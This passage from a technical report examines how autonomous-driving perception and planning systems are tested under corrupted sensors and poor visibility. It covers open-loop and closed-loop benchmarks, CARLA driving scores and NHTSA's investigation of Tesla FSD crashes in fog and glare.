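The same mistake is possible when a safety case relies on a second sensor. If a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians in some condition, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person 1% of the time. If they miss exactly the same people, the figure is 10%. The sensors' separate scores would be the same in both cases. The fusion benchmarks for 3D detectors are more informative, although they also score one moment at a time.

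#### The planner's response

The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, can reduce the harm from a missed object or make it worse. It might slow down because the camera image is poor, even if the detector has found nothing. It might also brake hard for a false detection. Studying these reactions requires testing the whole driving system.

### What happens when the whole system drives

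Researchers test driving systems in two ways. In an open-loop test, the system plans a path for a recorded drive, but its decisions don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the system controls the vehicle, so a small early mistake can change what its sensors record afterwards.

#### Navigation robots

Closed-loop corruption tests began with robots that navigate to a goal. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) corrupted both the camera images and the robot's movements. Some standard navigation systems did much worse or failed completely. Training on altered images and letting the system adapt to the new conditions restored some performance, but it stayed well below the level with clean input.

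*NavTrust* (2026) extended such tests to depth sensors and to the instructions that people give the robot. Performance dropped substantially across the seven approaches it covers. It also tested robustness methods on a real mobile robot, which few corruption benchmarks do, and found an improvement. But a robot in a building usually has time to stop and look again, which a car on a motorway doesn't.

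#### An open-loop test with missing images

*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) presents BridgeAD, which plans a vehicle's path from camera images, and tests it on nuScenes recordings with some or all of the images removed.

| Camera input | Average distance from the recorded path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.59 m | 0.09% |
| Front camera only | 0.68 m | 0.22% |
| Blank images | 2.76 m | 1.83% |

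Losing all but the front view more than doubled the collision rate but moved the planned path only 9 centimetres further from the recorded one. With blank images, collisions were about 20 times as frequent.

Even so, a system that received no camera images planned a collision-free path about 98% of the time, probably because most recorded moments are uneventful and a path that roughly continues the car's current motion hits nothing. A low collision rate in this kind of test is therefore poor evidence of safety. The test also stops after each planned path, before a car without working cameras would have time to leave its lane.

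Other results in *Bridging Past and Future* show that open-loop accuracy can rank systems wrongly even with clean images. On Bench2Drive, a set of tests in the CARLA driving simulator, UniAD's planned paths differed from the reference by 0.73 metres and TCP-traj's by 1.70 metres. But when the systems drove, TCP-traj completed 30% of its routes successfully and UniAD 16%. TCP-traj learned from an expert driving program, which may explain why it drove better. A detection score is a less direct measure of driving than the error in a planned path, so it needs at least as much checking.

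#### Corrupted sensors in a driving simulator

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) comes closest to a corruption benchmark for a whole driving system. In the CARLA simulator, a car with a front camera and a 64-beam lidar drives the full set of routes three times under each of three conditions: camera corrupted, lidar corrupted, and both corrupted. The same corruption affects every frame of a route, so the test includes the long series of misses that tests on single images leave out.

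The main measure is CARLA's driving score:

$$DS = RC \times IS$$

$RC$ is the percentage of the route the car completes, and $IS$ is a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic offence. A car that completes 90% of a route with a factor of 0.6 scores 54.

The test routes are new to the system, but the corruptions seem to come from the same catalogue the researchers use to augment the training data, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar faults.

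#### Weather that the simulator renders

A simulator can also create fog and darkness as part of the scene. *WZPlanner* (2026) tests planners on 76 scenarios, most of them at roadworks, and repeats each on a clear day, at a foggy dusk and on a stormy night, giving 228 routes for each of four methods. The road and traffic set-up are the same in all three versions, so changes of location don't complicate the comparison as they do between real datasets.

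The study's average also includes the low score of every drive in which the car crashes or gets blocked. The researchers rerun a route only if the simulator itself fails. Without this rule, the results could omit the worst routes of the system that crashed the most.

Its top system overall depends on the measure. A version that uses cameras and lidar had the highest driving score, while SimLingo had the highest success rate. In *WorkIng* (2026), a roadworks benchmark without sensor corruption, two planners had driving scores only 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, although one completed more of its routes and the other drove more safely.

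A driving score can't replace an acceptance criterion either, because it multiplies progress by safety, so a car that drives further can make up for some of its collisions. It can also penalise the right decision. If fog becomes too thick, the safest response may be to stop in a safe place, which ISO calls reaching a minimal risk condition, but a car that did this would lose most of its route completion. A safety case would need separate figures for collisions, unnecessary stops and justified stops. As with corrupted photographs, it would also need evidence that the simulated fog affects the sensors as real fog does.

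### A regulator's investigation of fog, glare and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver assistance system that the driver must supervise. NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. It had by then identified nine incidents, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the document that opened the new stage, NHTSA estimates that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles.

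The alleged defect concerns the software that should detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software didn't detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

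The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C include only one of the conditions that started the case, fog. Its brightness corruption is not a substitute for glare, because it lightens the whole image, whereas low sun can wipe out one part and leave the rest intact.

The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, show what kind of evidence a regulator can want. They include:

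- the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, and the greatest at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare;
- the accuracy with which it measures relative speed in each condition;
- the visibility range or fog density to which each figure applies;
- the time from the first appearance of an obstruction to its recognition, to the alert and to any handover to the driver;
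- the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for the software that detects poor visibility.

None of the 24 numbered requests mentions a corruption benchmark. One is for all of Tesla's tests and simulations related to the alleged defect, which would include such scores if Tesla had them. Tesla couldn't answer the questions about distance, density or time with an AP averaged over severity levels.

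The last of the listed questions matters because a detector that misses fewer objects can still be more dangerous if it fails without warning. Suppose detector A misses a stopped car in 20% of foggy approaches, but a monitor warns the driver in time in 95% of those cases. That leaves 1% of approaches with a miss and no timely warning. Detector B misses the car in only 5% of approaches, but the driver gets no warning in any of them. B would have the better detection score. Whether A is safer also depends on how often its monitor raises false alarms, since drivers may learn to ignore them.

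Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA granted a partial extension, giving the company until 23 September to answer a question about changes made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. An engineering analysis is an investigation, and the agency has not established in these documents that the system has a safety defect.

### What cheap screening can contribute

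The best argument for corruption tests in vehicle development is how long it takes to collect the alternative evidence. Suppose a developer wants to show that a car has fewer than one dangerous miss per 10,000 hours in fog. If such misses occur independently at a constant rate, the developer needs about 30,000 hours of foggy driving without a single one to reach 95% confidence:

$$e^{-30{,}000/10{,}000} = e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

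If fog makes up 1% of normal driving, collecting 30,000 hours of fog takes about 3 million hours on the road. A major software update could change the detector's behaviour and make the hours already collected less relevant. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the shift towards synthetic data to a similar cost problem.

The 75 corrupted versions of the Cityscapes validation set contain 37,500 images. A detector that processes 20 images a second finishes them in about half an hour, so engineers can repeat the test after every update with identical images and labels. If the detector starts missing people in lightly fogged images after an update, the update is almost certainly responsible, because nothing else has changed. A fleet on the road couldn't give such a clear comparison, because fog varies from day to day.

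A bad result is usually more useful than a good one. If a detector misses most pedestrians in light fog simulated from depth data, engineers have a reason to investigate before anyone drives the car in real fog. A detector that passes may still fail in glare, in thicker fog or because of a fault that the test doesn't include. Some bad results will be false alarms, caused by an artificial effect that no camera produces. Engineers can check for these with a small number of recordings from a test track or fog chamber, which costs much less than using those facilities to search for every weakness.

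With a few changes, the same software could produce figures more useful to a safety case than mPC. Developers would choose corruptions from the system's operational design domain, set their strength in physical units, apply them to video and report when the system first detects each object. Suppose such a test, confirmed on a track, shows that the car reliably detects a stopped vehicle at 40 metres in fog of a given density. With the reaction time and braking used above, the car can stop within that distance at speeds up to about 69 km/h. On a wet road, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, the limit falls to about 58 km/h. The developer could then restrict the system's speed in such fog or forbid its use there. The measures covered by ISO 21448 include functional restrictions of this kind.
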